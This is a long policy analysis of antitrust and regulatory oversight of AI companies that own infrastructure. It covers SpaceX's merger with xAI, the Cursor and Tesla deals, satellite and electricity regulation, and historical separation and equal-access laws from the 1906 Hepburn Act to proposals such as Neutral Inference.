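A purely conglomerate merger would be the hardest to stop. The US Supreme Court last blocked a deal on largely conglomerate grounds in 1967, when it made Procter & Gamble give up the bleach maker Clorox. The Court feared that Procter's advertising power would deter competitors, and it also thought Procter was likely to have entered the bleach market itself. Courts have seldom accepted such theories since. In 2023 the FTC challenged the drug company Amgen's purchase of Horizon because Amgen might bundle the two companies' drugs. They settled the case with an agreement that prohibited the bundling, so no court ruled on the theory.

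The European Commission has gone further. It blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell in 2001, partly because the two might bundle aircraft engines with other equipment. A European court upheld the decision in 2005 because of horizontal overlaps, but rejected the reasoning about bundling. In 2023 the Commission blocked Booking, a hotel-booking company, from buying the flight-booking company eTraveli, arguing that flights would bring more customers to Booking's dominant hotel business. Booking's appeal was still pending in May 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* (2026).

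The April draft makes this "entrenchment" of a dominant position a separate theory of harm. It would apply to a merger that gave a dominant company data or other assets that make its market harder to enter. It would also apply when a wider range of products gives a company more bargaining power over its customers. If the court upholds the Booking decision, the Commission could use the entrenchment theory against a dominant satellite or phone network operator that bought an AI assistant to attract and keep subscribers, even if rival assistants could still use the network.

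## How regulators have treated the current deals

A competition authority can apply these legal tests before a merger closes only if someone tells it about the merger. There is no public sign that either American agency examined SpaceX's $250 billion takeover of xAI in advance.

### Whether anyone reviewed the purchase of xAI

The FTC publishes monthly lists of deals that it and the Department of Justice have cleared before the end of the waiting period. SpaceX's purchase of xAI is not in the February list (*Granting of Requests for Early Termination of the Waiting Period*, 2026) or the March list. This is only weak evidence that the companies did not file, because the lists leave out any deal whose waiting period ran its full length. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) credited antitrust lawyers in Washington, London and Brussels with advising SpaceX, but a company needs such advice whether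 it files or relies on an exemption. Patel wrote in *The $1.25 Trillion Deal That Skipped the Line* that neither company had confirmed a filing or answered reporters' questions about one.

The likely exemption is for companies under the same control. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Intraperson transactions* exempts a deal in which the buyer and the target are the same "person", which includes an individual and every company that individual controls. For this exemption, controlling a company with shares means holding at least half the votes. FTC staff once refused the exemption to a parent company that controlled a subsidiary only through a right to appoint directors. In another case, they agreed that a company did not have to file when it bought a sister company with the same majority owner.

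Musk met this test at SpaceX, where he held 79 per cent of the votes and 42 per cent of the equity, according to Patel. His share of xAI's votes is not public, though the law firm Mogin Law, in *Jane! Stop this Crazy Thing!*, calls him its majority owner. SpaceX's accounts are better evidence, because in them SpaceX treats itself and xAI as companies under common control. American accounting practice generally uses that term only when one holder has more than half of the votes in each company.

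SpaceX and xAI announced their merger on the day it took effect. Companies that notify regulators of a deal normally have to wait 30 days before completing it. The timing is therefore further evidence that the exemption applied, and the companies probably filed nothing.

The exemption is based on the assumption that little changes when one person already controls both companies. That is roughly true of Musk's own incentives. If he owned 42 per cent of SpaceX and half of xAI before the merger, he could already gain from refusing to launch a rival's satellites, even if the refusal cost SpaceX money. But the merger removed an important source of resistance, because SpaceX's other shareholders, who had a reason to oppose such a refusal, now share in the gain.

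Mogin Law argues that the agencies should investigate anyway, as the law allows. It points out that only SpaceX combines its own rockets, a working satellite network, AI models and an application for orbital data centres. But the market Mogin Law wants to protect barely exists, and the firm names Google, Axiom Space, Loft Orbital and Starcloud among the companies trying to enter it. Patel considers foreclosure plausible but thinks courts would find the theory speculative today, and expects the agencies to wait until a separation is impractical.

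An investigation in early 2026 would probably have found little harm, since computing in orbit costs more than computing on the ground. The exemption's main drawback was that regulators did not receive the internal documents about competition that companies must hand over when they notify a merger. Those documents might have shown how SpaceX planned to treat other AI developers that wanted launches.

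### Tesla's small stake and the Cursor purchase

The agencies did receive a filing about a much smaller transaction. Tesla had invested $2 billion in xAI, and the merger turned its xAI shares into SpaceX shares. The FTC's March list shows that Tesla got early clearance on 11 March 2026 and that Musk was the other party. The list does not name SpaceX, but Analytics Insight's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Equity After FTC Clearance* reports that the FTC's record does.

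The filings name Musk as the "acquired person" because he controls SpaceX. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the term means whoever controls the company whose shares change hands, even if someone else sells them. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) read the filings as showing that Musk was selling shares to Tesla and other investors, but they do not show this.

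The size of Tesla's stake in SpaceX also fits a conversion from xAI shares. According to Patel, the merger valued xAI at $75.46 a share and gave 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each one. Tesla's $2 billion investment would therefore have become about 3.8 million SpaceX shares, or 19 million after SpaceX's five-for-one split in May. 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Just Told the SEC What Could Crash Its Stock Overnight* (2026) puts Tesla's holding at 18,990,195 shares. The stake was worth $2.56 billion at the June offering price and amounted to about 0.15 per cent of SpaceX.

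Tesla had to notify regulators of a stake that gave it no influence, while Musk could combine two companies without notifying them. The filing also shows that the rules treat Tesla as separate from Musk, who has only about a fifth of its votes, so a merger between Tesla and SpaceX would not have qualified for the exemption.

Musk did not control Cursor before the purchase. The buyer may not start running the target's business until an American waiting period ends. The Next Web reported in *xAI told staff to stop mingling with Cursor employees* that xAI's engineers could share data and code with Cursor to train a joint model, but could not use Cursor's resources for anything else. Managers warned them that investigators could subpoena their conversations. Patel cites a record $5.6 million penalty against three oil producers for combining their operations too early.

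Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Is Planning to Buy Startup Cursor 30 Days After IPO* (2026) reported that SpaceX expected to complete its purchase of Cursor in July. SatNews' *SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition* (2026) reported that the company finished the regulatory procedures in August, about eight weeks after the binding agreement. A late filing or a foreign review could also have caused the delay, so it isn't evidence that anyone had serious doubts. American agencies don't explain why they clear a deal, so it is unclear whether they considered how Cursor would treat Anthropic's models.

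#### The case that the purchase helps competition

IPWatchdog's *Re-Spacing Cursor in the AI Stack*, written before the deal was certain, argues that the deal would strengthen competition. Cursor had a popular product but depended on other companies' models and computing capacity. It had built its own model, Composer, on Kimi, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. SpaceX had the computing capacity, but few programmers used its models. Together they could train a stronger model and challenge Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot, all backed by larger developers.

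According to the essay, the two companies also competed, because xAI had its own coding model, but the overlap was marginal. The essay also describes the risk of foreclosure as low, because programmers have other code editors, SpaceX's models trail the leaders, and SpaceX has kept renting computing capacity to Anthropic.

This argument is persuasive about the market for coding tools, because the leaders usually face more pressure when the third or fourth competitor buys what it lacks. It is less persuasive about the model developers who reach programmers through Cursor. In *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026), PitchBook called Cursor's neutrality between models its strongest advantage and expected SpaceX to push the editor towards Grok. If that happens, a small developer with a good coding model will lose a way to reach programmers, while Anthropic and OpenAI will lose much less because they have their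 own tools. PitchBook also thought the change would drive users away, which gives SpaceX a reason to keep offering rival models.

### The merger with Tesla that no agency reviewed

The Tesla talks drew more attention from regulators than the xAI purchase had, although they never produced a deal. In *SpaceX-Tesla merger could face antitrust scrutiny* (Gold, 2026), a former Justice Department official said the risks were real, even though regulators tend to think vertical mergers make supply chains more efficient. The official gave the example of a future in which only Tesla's cars could use Starlink, as summarised in 新浪财经's *美媒：SpaceX与特斯拉的合并或面临反垄断审查* (2026).

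That would be a weak case today. Other carmakers connect their vehicles through mobile networks, which cover most of the roads people drive on. Tesla also sells only about 2 per cent of the world's new cars, so SpaceX would be giving up nearly all its possible customers in the car industry to favour Tesla. The case would become stronger if robotaxis needed a satellite link to work safely and Tesla had a large share of robotaxis. 新浪财经 noted that the outcome would also have depended on how willing the Trump administration's enforcers were to confront Musk, a major Republican donor.

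Foreign authorities could have mattered more. Companies must notify the European Commission of a merger if their combined worldwide sales exceed €5 billion and at least two of them each sell more than €250 million in the EU. Stanciuc (2026), in *Musk was asked why Tesla and SpaceX are still separate companies*, concluded that a merger of the two would very likely meet this test, though SpaceX does not publish its European sales. She also noted that the EU is paying for a rival to Starlink, so the Commission would have been judging a competitor of its own project. China would have had to approve the deal too, and Dina (2026), in *SpaceX-Tesla merger may need a 20% premium and EU and China clearance*, suggested that SpaceX's work for the American military might worry Beijing.

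Nathan Johnson, a Democrat, was elected Texas attorney general on 3 November 2026. Asked nine days later about a possible merger of Tesla and SpaceX, he said that any merger of such importance should get close scrutiny but declined to discuss the details of this one, according to 金融界's *德州候任总检察长称将严格审查特斯拉与SpaceX的潜在合并交易* (2026). His remarks were milder than some headlines implied. His complaint was mainly the political one that the state's Republican leaders had treated Musk too gently.

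As Texas attorney general, Johnson could have demanded documents and asked a court to stop the deal between Tesla and SpaceX. Prior (2026), in *Texas AG-Elect Threatens Merger Review*, explains that these powers come from a 1983 Texas law prohibiting acquisitions that may substantially reduce competition. Texas joined a case against the merger of T-Mobile and Sprint in 2019, but those two companies competed directly. Prior expected a challenge to Tesla and SpaceX to be hard to win, but thought the delay would hurt the companies. The talks collapsed over price in December, before Johnson took office, so no authority had to decide on the deal.

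### A licence for a million satellites

SpaceX asked the FCC to authorise up to one million data-centre satellites shortly before it announced the xAI merger. According to Patel, the application contained no timetable or cost estimate, and the FCC accepted it on 5 February 2026 and took comments until 6 March.

Amazon asked the FCC to reject the application, arguing that the plan was speculative and left out basic technical facts. While the case was still open, the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, publicly told Amazon to concentrate on its own satellite network, which was about 1,000 satellites short of its next deadline. He did not address Amazon's objection to the plan. Amazon's position then became more awkward when Bezos's Blue Origin also applied for data-centre satellites.

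Some arithmetic supports Amazon's doubts. American authorities allow roughly 145 Starship launches a year. If each carried a full load of 60 satellites, SpaceX would launch 8,700 satellites a year and need about 115 years to reach a million. If each satellite lasted five years, no more than about 43,500 would ever be working at once.

The FCC normally requires an operator to launch half of its satellites within six years and the rest within nine. These deadlines matter for competition because they stop a company from reserving frequencies and orbits that it cannot use, which would leave less room for others. SpaceX asked the FCC to waive them. At 8,700 satellites a year, it would have about a tenth of the required half-million in place after six years.

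The FCC approved the network in November 2026. It must decide whether a licence serves the public interest, and it can consider competition in that decision. But a satellite licence deals with radio interference, orbits and the disposal of old satellites, so it is poorly suited to the main worry about SpaceX and AI, that the company might refuse or delay launches of other developers' computers. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches, but it reviews them for safety and national security and does not consider whose satellites were delayed.

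The FCC also reviews deals that transfer control of a licence, and it has used those reviews to impose conditions that protect competitors. It had no such opportunity with the xAI merger, because Musk controlled SpaceX's licences before and after the deal.

### Electricity rules for data centres

Electricity regulators have spent more time on data centres than satellite regulators have, mostly on who pays for the grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale electricity and transmission between states. In November 2024 it voted two to one against a plan for Amazon's data centre to take 480 megawatts directly from the Susquehanna nuclear plant, up from 300. Other utilities had complained that a data centre connected this way would rely on the grid as a backup without paying its share. Amazon and the plant's owner, Talen, later changed their contract so that the electricity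 would travel over the grid.

In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM, the regional grid operator, to write clear rules for data centres beside power plants. Under PJM's usual approach, a data centre that uses 500 megawatts and gets 400 from the plant next door would pay for transmission as though it took all 500 from the grid. The order lets it reserve and pay for only 100 if it can cut its consumption to 100 when the plant stops. Companies that cannot interrupt their computing will have to pay for more transmission.

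The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked FERC in October 2025 for wider rules on connecting customers that use more than 20 megawatts. His proposal would make these customers pay for all the grid improvements they need, and connect them faster if they agree to be cut off at busy times or bring their own power plants. State regulators objected that connecting retail customers is their job.

The faster connection would favour companies that own generators, but it need not favour vertical integration. A developer without a power plant could contract with someone who builds one beside its data centre. That would be harder if the developer's rivals already owned the few available turbines and sites. FERC's rules do not address that situation.

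FERC can act against a utility whose terms for transmission are unduly discriminatory, so an AI developer could complain if a utility with its own AI business put the developer at the back of the queue. When a company buys existing power plants, FERC also checks whether the purchase gives it market power over electricity, but not how the purchase affects competition in AI.

Much of what SpaceX and Google are building falls outside these rules. Many of Intersect's projects are on the separate grid that covers most of Texas, which FERC does not regulate in this way. Memphis gets its electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned company that is exempt from most of FERC's powers over rates and access. In 2025 Texas passed its own law on large customers, which aims to keep the grid reliable. It requires new customers of 75 megawatts or more to be able to reduce consumption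 in an emergency and lets regulators review data centres that connect beside existing power plants.

### Inquiries into AI partnerships and cloud services

Competition authorities have looked more directly at the companies that rent out computing capacity. In January 2025 the FTC's staff published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The study is better evidence than press reports because the FTC used its power to demand contracts and internal documents. In return for investing, the cloud companies received rights to a share of the developers' revenue or profits, some say in the developers' decisions and access to confidential information. The developers also had to spend much of that money on their investors' cloud services.

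The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for other developers to get computing capacity and for the partners to switch suppliers. Ferguson, then a commissioner, supported the factual parts of the study but objected to its discussion of possible harm. The study led to no penalty or order.

The concern about switching suppliers has partly eased since the study. Anthropic now rents computing capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and OpenAI also uses several suppliers. However, these are the largest customers in the market, and the study contains little about developers that need a few thousand chips. It also predates SpaceX becoming a large supplier.

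In March 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that it could not investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI under merger law, because Microsoft had significant influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. The CMA had already closed similar inquiries into Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. Companies can also avoid a merger review by licensing a start-up's technology and hiring its staff. IPWatchdog suggests that Nvidia did this with the chip designer Groq because it had earlier failed to buy Arm.

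The CMA got further with ordinary cloud services. In July 2025 it found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of British spending on them, and that fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched supplier in a year. It blamed technical obstacles and the fees for moving data out. It also found that Microsoft harmed Amazon and Google by charging more for its software when customers ran it on those rivals' clouds. This is the clearest official finding of vertical harm through raising rivals' costs in this part of the industry, though it concerns office and database software more than AI. The inquiry group recommended using Britain's new digital-markets law against both companies. In March 2026 the CMA decided to start with Microsoft's business software, after both companies offered changes on data fees.

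The European Commission opened three inquiries in November 2025. Two concern whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes special duties on the largest platforms. The Act's automatic thresholds are based on user numbers, which suits social networks better than cloud services whose customers are companies. The third inquiry concerns whether the Act's duties would work for cloud services. From January 2027, another EU law, the Data Act, bans fees for switching cloud supplier.

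Making it cheaper to switch suppliers would help an AI developer leave one that treated it badly, but only if another had chips to rent. None of these measures would stop SpaceX from ending its agreement with Anthropic on 90 days' notice.

### Harms that cross several layers

The table shows which American agency is closest to each kind of conduct and what its usual work would leave out.

| Conduct | Closest agency | What it normally examines | What it would leave out |
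|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX flies its own data-centre satellites before a rival's | Federal Aviation Administration | Safety of each launch | The order in which customers fly |
| SpaceX reserves more orbits than it can fill | FCC | Interference, debris and launch deadlines | The effect on rival AI developers |
| An AI company buys power plants or turbines that a rival needs | FERC, for existing plants | Market power over electricity | Turbine orders, and competition in AI |
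| A cloud owner takes capacity back from a rival developer | None | Nothing until someone complains | The contract, unless an agency demands it |
| One person merges two companies they control | FTC and Justice Department | Nothing in advance | The companies' documents and plans |

Sector regulators see events in their own industry as they happen but have no reason to trace the effects into another. The FTC and the Justice Department can investigate across these industries, but they usually learn of such events from a merger filing or a complaint. Rivals may hesitate to complain about a company that launches their satellites or rents them chips.

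An agency that looks at too few layers can also reach the wrong conclusion. In the earlier example of a company that might refuse to launch a rival's orbital AI service, an agency that counted only launch and AI would conclude that the company had no reason to refuse. If it also counted the company's new satellite subscribers, it would conclude that the company did have a reason. If it then added the rent that the rival paid for the network, it would return to its first conclusion.

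Amazon's launch delays are an example of the problem. When the FCC waived Amazon's deadline, it had Amazon's explanation of why the satellites were late. To decide whether SpaceX had contributed, the FCC would have needed to know when other customers had ordered and flown, but it did not need those dates to decide on an extension.

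## Proposed rules and the record of similar laws

No American agency routinely checks whether a company is using rockets or power plants to hold back its rivals in AI. Most proposals to fill this gap would either forbid a company to own both an AI business and this kind of infrastructure, or require it to treat rivals the same way it treats its own AI business. Congress and federal regulators have tried both approaches in other industries since 1906, and companies found ways around most of the rules.

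### Blocking or undoing a merger

The week after SpaceX announced its merger with xAI, the political newsletter Slow Boring published *Don’t let Elon Musk monopolize space compute*, which argued that the government should prohibit the merger. The essay accepts that orbital data centres may not work soon, but warns that if they do, SpaceX could turn its lead in launch into a lead in AI. It also argues that the merger has no rationale except an anticompetitive one, but this overlooks xAI's need for money.

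In comments below the essay, readers objected that no market for orbital computing existed yet. One doubted that any other company had serious plans for it, although Starcloud, an orbital computing start-up, had put a test satellite with an Nvidia chip into orbit in November 2025. The satellite flew on a SpaceX rocket, so the launch gives little reason to think that SpaceX was foreclosing competitors.

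An agency would now have to undo the merger, which American law allows even decades later. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company du Pont over a 23 per cent stake in General Motors that it had bought about 40 years earlier. The stake had helped du Pont sell paint and fabrics to the carmaker.

Undoing the merger would mean dividing the company's debts, staff and contracts, and xAI might then struggle to pay for new data centres. That could hurt Anthropic and Google, which rent them. Musk would still control both companies unless the order made him sell shares in one. Even so, SpaceX's other shareholders would again have a reason to resist favours to xAI.

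### Proposals to separate the layers

Structural separation forbids one firm from owning two specified layers, whether it bought or built them. Lina Khan, a legal scholar who later chaired the FTC, argued for applying it to Amazon, Google, Facebook and Apple in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019).

She argues mainly that a company under a non-discrimination duty still gains by favouring its own business, so a regulator has to keep watching it. If the company cannot own that business, it has much less reason to discriminate. Separation also stops a company from studying its customers' confidential data to compete with them, and from using protected profits to enter their markets.

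Khan points to mergers that the government allowed on conditions. Comcast bought the television company NBCUniversal in 2011 and paid $800,000 the next year to settle a finding that it had broken one of the conditions. The Justice Department also investigated whether Live Nation, which merged with Ticketmaster in 2010, was breaking its promises by pressing concert venues to use its ticketing service. Both cases support her view that such conditions are hard to enforce, but they do not show that separation would have cost less.

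In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) propose separating cloud computing from AI models and applications, so that cloud companies would sell computing capacity much as utilities sell electricity. They leave open whether a cloud company could also design chips. They argue that a regulator could enforce the rule fairly easily, because it would only have to check whether a company owns a forbidden business.

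They also recognise that separation alone is not enough, because a cloud company with no models of its own could still serve one developer first, for example in return for a higher price. They would therefore add a duty to serve all developers on equal terms. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists other possible separations, including a ban on chip designers investing in AI developers.

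#### The National AI Charter Act

On 1 October 2026, Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of Congress whose Seattle district includes Amazon's headquarters, published the year's most far-reaching American proposal. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) describes a plan to require every AI company to hold a federal charter, as national banks do. Congress would decide whether to charter companies worth $1 billion or more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A new authority would decide on the rest, and every charter would come up for renewal after ten years.

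Under Representative Jayapal's plan, a chartered company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. It could not run a search engine or social network, or own businesses in retail, banking or pharmaceuticals. The plan would also ban shared boards, cross-shareholdings and exclusive bundles. On 1 December, Jayapal confirmed that Amazon Web Services would have to give up either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*).

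SpaceX would probably have to give up X and choose between Grok and its Colossus data centres. Google could not keep both Gemini and its search engine. The ban on cross-shareholdings seems aimed at stakes such as Google's in Anthropic and Microsoft's in OpenAI. But Broadband Breakfast notes that the plan does not define "AI company" or explain how it would treat particular corporate structures, so it is unclear whether rockets or satellite networks would count as infrastructure. The plan is also only a framework. Even if Jayapal turns it into a bill and Congress passes it, President Trump could veto it.

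The drawback of any such split is that model developers would have to rent what they now own. Rents can be high, as Anthropic's payments to SpaceX show. Much of a high rent just moves money from one company to another, but a developer that pays it on every chip will charge more or offer less. Google would also lose some of the benefit of designing its chips and models together. SpaceX would lose less, because it already rents out much of its capacity.

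### The record of separation laws

#### Railways and coal, 1906

By 1900 a few railways had captured the market for anthracite, or hard coal. Six firms owned 90 per cent of the deposits. Independent mines complained that the railways would not give them enough wagons, while the railways' own coal moved freely.

The "commodities clause" of the Hepburn Act of 1906 banned railways from carrying goods they had produced or owned, or in which they had "any interest direct or indirect". As Khan recounts, the first version covered all common carriers, including oil and gas pipelines. Lobbying narrowed it to railways, and senators added an exception for timber.

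States had encouraged the railways to buy mines, and the railways did not want to sell them. The Supreme Court gave them two alternatives in 1909. A railway could carry coal it had mined if it sold the coal before loading it, and it could carry coal from a separate company in which it held shares. One railway then set up a coal company that had the same directors and office as the railway, and dictated its contracts. Another railway and its coal business had the same holding company.

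The Court closed these routes between 1911 and 1920 by examining whether the two companies acted independently, rather than who formally owned the coal. By 1920 the clause was 14 years old, and railways still dominated the coal industry, partly because J.P. Morgan and other large banks held interests in both.

A modern version that looked only at corporate ownership would not have covered SpaceX and xAI before their merger, even though Musk controlled both. A literal version for rockets would stop SpaceX from launching Starlink satellites, because they are its own goods, and that is probably much further than the rule's supporters want to go.

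#### Aircraft and airlines, 1934

In the early 1930s three holding companies owned both aircraft factories and most of the large American airlines. Boeing belonged to the same group as United Air Lines, and it reserved the first 60 of its fast new airliner, the 247, for United. TWA, a rival airline, could not wait and asked Douglas to build something better. The plane Douglas built led to the DC-3, which soon dominated air travel. Boeing built only 75 of the 247.

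Congress acted instead because, after private meetings in 1930, the Post Office had given the three groups nearly all the airmail contracts that kept airlines in business. The Air Mail Act of 1934 reopened the contracts to bidding and banned airlines with airmail contracts from having ties to aircraft makers. Boeing's group split into Boeing, United Air Lines and United Aircraft, which made engines and other equipment.

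The Act also excluded the companies that had taken part in the 1930 meetings, but several reorganised under new names. American Airways, for example, became American Airlines. North American Aviation, an aircraft maker, kept Eastern Air Lines until 1938.

After the split, American airlines bought from several competing manufacturers for decades. The Act only partly explains this, since Douglas had already beaten Boeing before Congress passed it. From 1938 the government also controlled routes and fares, which makes the effect of the split hard to isolate.

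TWA's request to Douglas after Boeing's refusal resembles Amazon's order for 120 launches on New Glenn, but Douglas produced an alternative much faster. It flew a prototype within a year of TWA's request, whereas Blue Origin announced New Glenn in 2016 and first launched it in 2025. A refusal to supply could do much more lasting harm when a rival needs nine years to develop an alternative instead of one.

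#### Utility holding companies, 1935

Eight holding companies controlled 73 per cent of the investor-owned American electricity industry in 1932. Many held their utilities through several tiers of other companies, which let their owners control utilities in many states with a small investment. The holding companies charged those utilities inflated fees for management and construction, and customers paid the fees through their electricity bills. State regulators could not regulate a parent company in another state.

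The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 limited each holding company to one connected utility system and to businesses closely related to it. The Act also required the Securities and Exchange Commission's approval for many dealings between a holding company and its utilities.

The industry at first refused to register and challenged the law in court, and the Supreme Court did not uphold the break-up rule until 1946. The number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 by 1958. Later owners structured their holdings to avoid the Act. Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, held about 80 per cent of the economic value of the utility owner MidAmerican but less than 10 per cent of its votes, because 10 per cent would have brought it under the Act.

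Congress repealed the Act in 2005. Supporters of repeal argued that the law kept investment out of an industry that state and federal regulators could now supervise. Berkshire soon took voting control of MidAmerican, which bought another large utility, PacifiCorp, in 2006.

An AI company can now buy a utility that serves the public if regulators agree, which it could hardly have done under the old law. But that law would not have stopped SpaceX from running turbines for its own data centres, because it covered only companies that sold electricity, and from 1992 it exempted plants that sold only at wholesale. Bringing it back would therefore prevent the old abuse of charging households for an affiliate's costs, but would do little about the gas turbines and nuclear contracts that AI companies now compete for.

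#### Telephones, 1971 to 1996

AT&T owned most American local telephone lines and the main long-distance network, and it made its own equipment. Competing long-distance companies needed its local lines to reach their customers. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, alleging that it had refused to connect competitors to these lines or had given them worse connections.

The 1982 decree separated AT&T from its local companies, which became seven regional ones in 1984. The regional companies could not sell long-distance service between regions or make equipment. They also had a non-discrimination duty to give every long-distance company access "equal in type, quality, and price" to AT&T's.

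AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 per cent in 1984 to below 60 per cent ten years later. Prices fell too, though partly because regulators cut the fees that long-distance companies paid to local ones. The regional companies gradually weakened the decree by asking Judge Harold Greene, who administered it for 12 years, for one exception after another. They then persuaded Congress to replace it with the Telecommunications Act of 1996. In 2005 one of the regional companies, SBC, bought AT&T and took its name.

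The breakup of AT&T is the best evidence that separation can open a market to competitors, but the conditions were favourable. The boundary between local and long-distance calls was fairly clear, a court had already heard most of the evidence, and one judge supervised the result effectively full-time.

The FCC had much more trouble where technology blurred the boundary. In 1971 it allowed telephone companies to enter data processing only through separate subsidiaries with their own staff, accounts and equipment. Services that both carried and processed data fit neither category, so in 1980 the FCC drew a new line between "basic" transmission and "enhanced" services. In 1986 it decided that the public was losing too much efficiency and innovation because of separation, and replaced it with equal access. A federal appeals court twice rejected the change because the FCC had not explained well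 enough how it would prevent discrimination.

Amazon's Bedrock service, which provides other companies' AI models on Amazon's computers, would also be hard to classify under Jayapal's plan. If Bedrock counts as infrastructure, Amazon could keep choosing which models to promote. If it counts as an AI system, Amazon might have to stop offering competitors' models, leaving customers with less choice.

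### Duties to serve rivals on equal terms

A non-discrimination duty lets a company keep both layers but requires it to serve rivals as it serves itself. *Essential Platforms*, by the legal scholar Nikolas Guggenberger, proposes that courts create such duties by reviving the essential facilities doctrine for digital companies. This would not require a new statute, but the Supreme Court's decision in *Trinko* is an obstacle. Most other proposals would have Congress or a regulator create the duties.

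#### Open access to power lines, 1996

Electricity is the closest test of such a duty, because many utilities owned both the power lines and the plants that competed to use them. In April 1996 FERC ordered the utilities it regulates to open their lines to other producers. Each utility had to publish its terms and use its own lines on the same terms. It also had to separate its transmission staff from the staff who sold its power, and post each line's spare capacity on a public website. FERC considered making utilities sell their lines or plants, but chose this milder rule.

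The rule let independent producers reach distant customers, but it left utilities with an incentive and some means to discriminate. In 1999 FERC concluded that discrimination remained a problem and urged utilities to hand control of their lines to independent grid operators such as PJM. FERC rewrote the rule in 2007, partly because utilities used their own methods to calculate spare capacity, so a utility could follow the published terms and still keep a rival off its lines by reporting that they were full.

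Independent operators now run the grid for about two-thirds of American electricity demand. The economist Steve Cicala compared areas that switched to markets run by these operators between 1999 and 2012 with areas that had not yet switched. He estimated in 2022 that the markets saved about $3 billion a year in production costs, because cheaper plants ran in place of more expensive ones. The 1996 rule also required utilities to publish fair terms in the areas they still controlled, so that duty alone does not explain the saving.

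A cloud company could use the utilities' excuse and tell a rival developer that it was full while keeping chips in reserve for its own models, because only a data centre's owner knows how many of its chips are free. Computing capacity has no independent operator, and creating one would be harder than it was for power lines. Electricity is the same whoever produces it, but developers write software for particular chips and need thousands of them in one place.

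#### Launch

Slow Boring proposed that, if the merger went ahead, SpaceX should be subject to common-carrier rules like those for railways and telephone companies. SpaceX could set its own launch prices but would have to publish them and offer them to everyone, including Musk's other businesses. The government could drop the rules once there were three or four capable launch companies. The duty would not apply until a developer wanted to compute in orbit, so it would impose little burden if orbital data centres failed.

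A rule requiring equal prices would not achieve much by itself. Suppose a launch costs SpaceX $20 million and it charges everyone $60 million, including its own AI business. A rival developer spends $60 million per launch, but SpaceX spends only $20 million because its AI business's payment stays inside the company. SpaceX therefore has a $40 million advantage on every launch, unless its rockets are full and it could have sold that launch to another customer. To remove the advantage, a regulator would have to limit the price, which would require knowing SpaceX's costs.

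The rule would also have to cover the order of flights. Outsiders cannot compare Amazon's wait for its ten Falcon 9 launches with other customers' waits, because SpaceX publishes no record of when each customer booked. A regulator could require SpaceX to publish this record, with exceptions for military launches and for satellites that arrive late. Outsiders could then check whether Starlink's competitors wait longer than other customers.

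#### Computing capacity

Narechania and Sitaraman would require cloud companies to accept all customers at public, uniform prices, and would require chip designers and manufacturers to serve customers equally while chips are scarce. They consider such duties second best, because regulators must investigate conduct and affected customers may be afraid to complain.

A shortage makes equal treatment hard to define. If a company has 1,000 megawatts, wants 600 for its own models and receives requests for another 900, it can give everyone two-thirds of what they asked for, including 400 megawatts for itself. But every customer would then have a reason to ask for more than it needs, as developers already do when they request grid connections. And a company that is allowed to keep only 400 of the 1,000 megawatts it built might build fewer next time, which would make the shortage worse.

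A narrower duty to give a year's notice before taking large amounts of capacity back from a competitor could avoid much of this. A regulator would only have to read the contracts to check compliance. The 90 days' notice in SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic is far less time than anyone needs to build a large data centre. Suppliers would probably charge more if they could not take capacity back at short notice, and tenants might have to accept a longer commitment in return.

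Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026) reported in June that Senators Chuck Grassley and Amy Klobuchar had reintroduced an online platform competition bill, and that the industry again opposed it. An earlier version, which a Senate committee approved in 2022, would have barred the largest platforms from favouring their own products. Such a rule might cover an assistant inside a social network or a phone's operating system, but it would not cover rockets or power plants.

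#### Neutral Inference

The most detailed proposal for access to AI models is "Neutral Inference", which Besanson sets out in *The Inference Bottleneck*. Inference is the running of a trained model to answer requests. The scheme would apply only to a provider that met four conditions at once:

- More than half of the quality of its customers' apps depends on the provider's service.
- The provider competes with those customers in several product categories.
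- Tests find a service gap of more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or the provider withholds a much stronger model from most customers without adequate explanation.
- Customers would find it hard to switch.

For withheld models, the test multiplies the difference in capability by the share of paying customers excluded. If a restricted model scored 30 per cent better than the public one and 90 per cent of customers could not use it, the result would be 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, above the proposed limit of 0.2.

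Besanson would already designate Google and OpenAI, and monitor Anthropic's coding business and Microsoft. These judgements are premature because the third condition requires a measured gap, and he has only calculated the gaps. His formula, applied to his values for Google, gives a gap too small to qualify.

A designated provider would have four duties. The first would bar it from giving its own apps materially better service than it gives similar outside customers. It would publish its error rates, usage limits and response times, including the times for the slowest 5 per cent and 1 per cent of requests. Auditors would check compliance by sending matched pairs of requests. The slowest requests matter because an average can hide them. For example, the difference is trivial if a provider's own app typically answers in 2 seconds and a rival's in 2.1, but users will notice if the slowest 1 per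 cent of requests take 8 seconds in the provider's app and 20 in the rival's.

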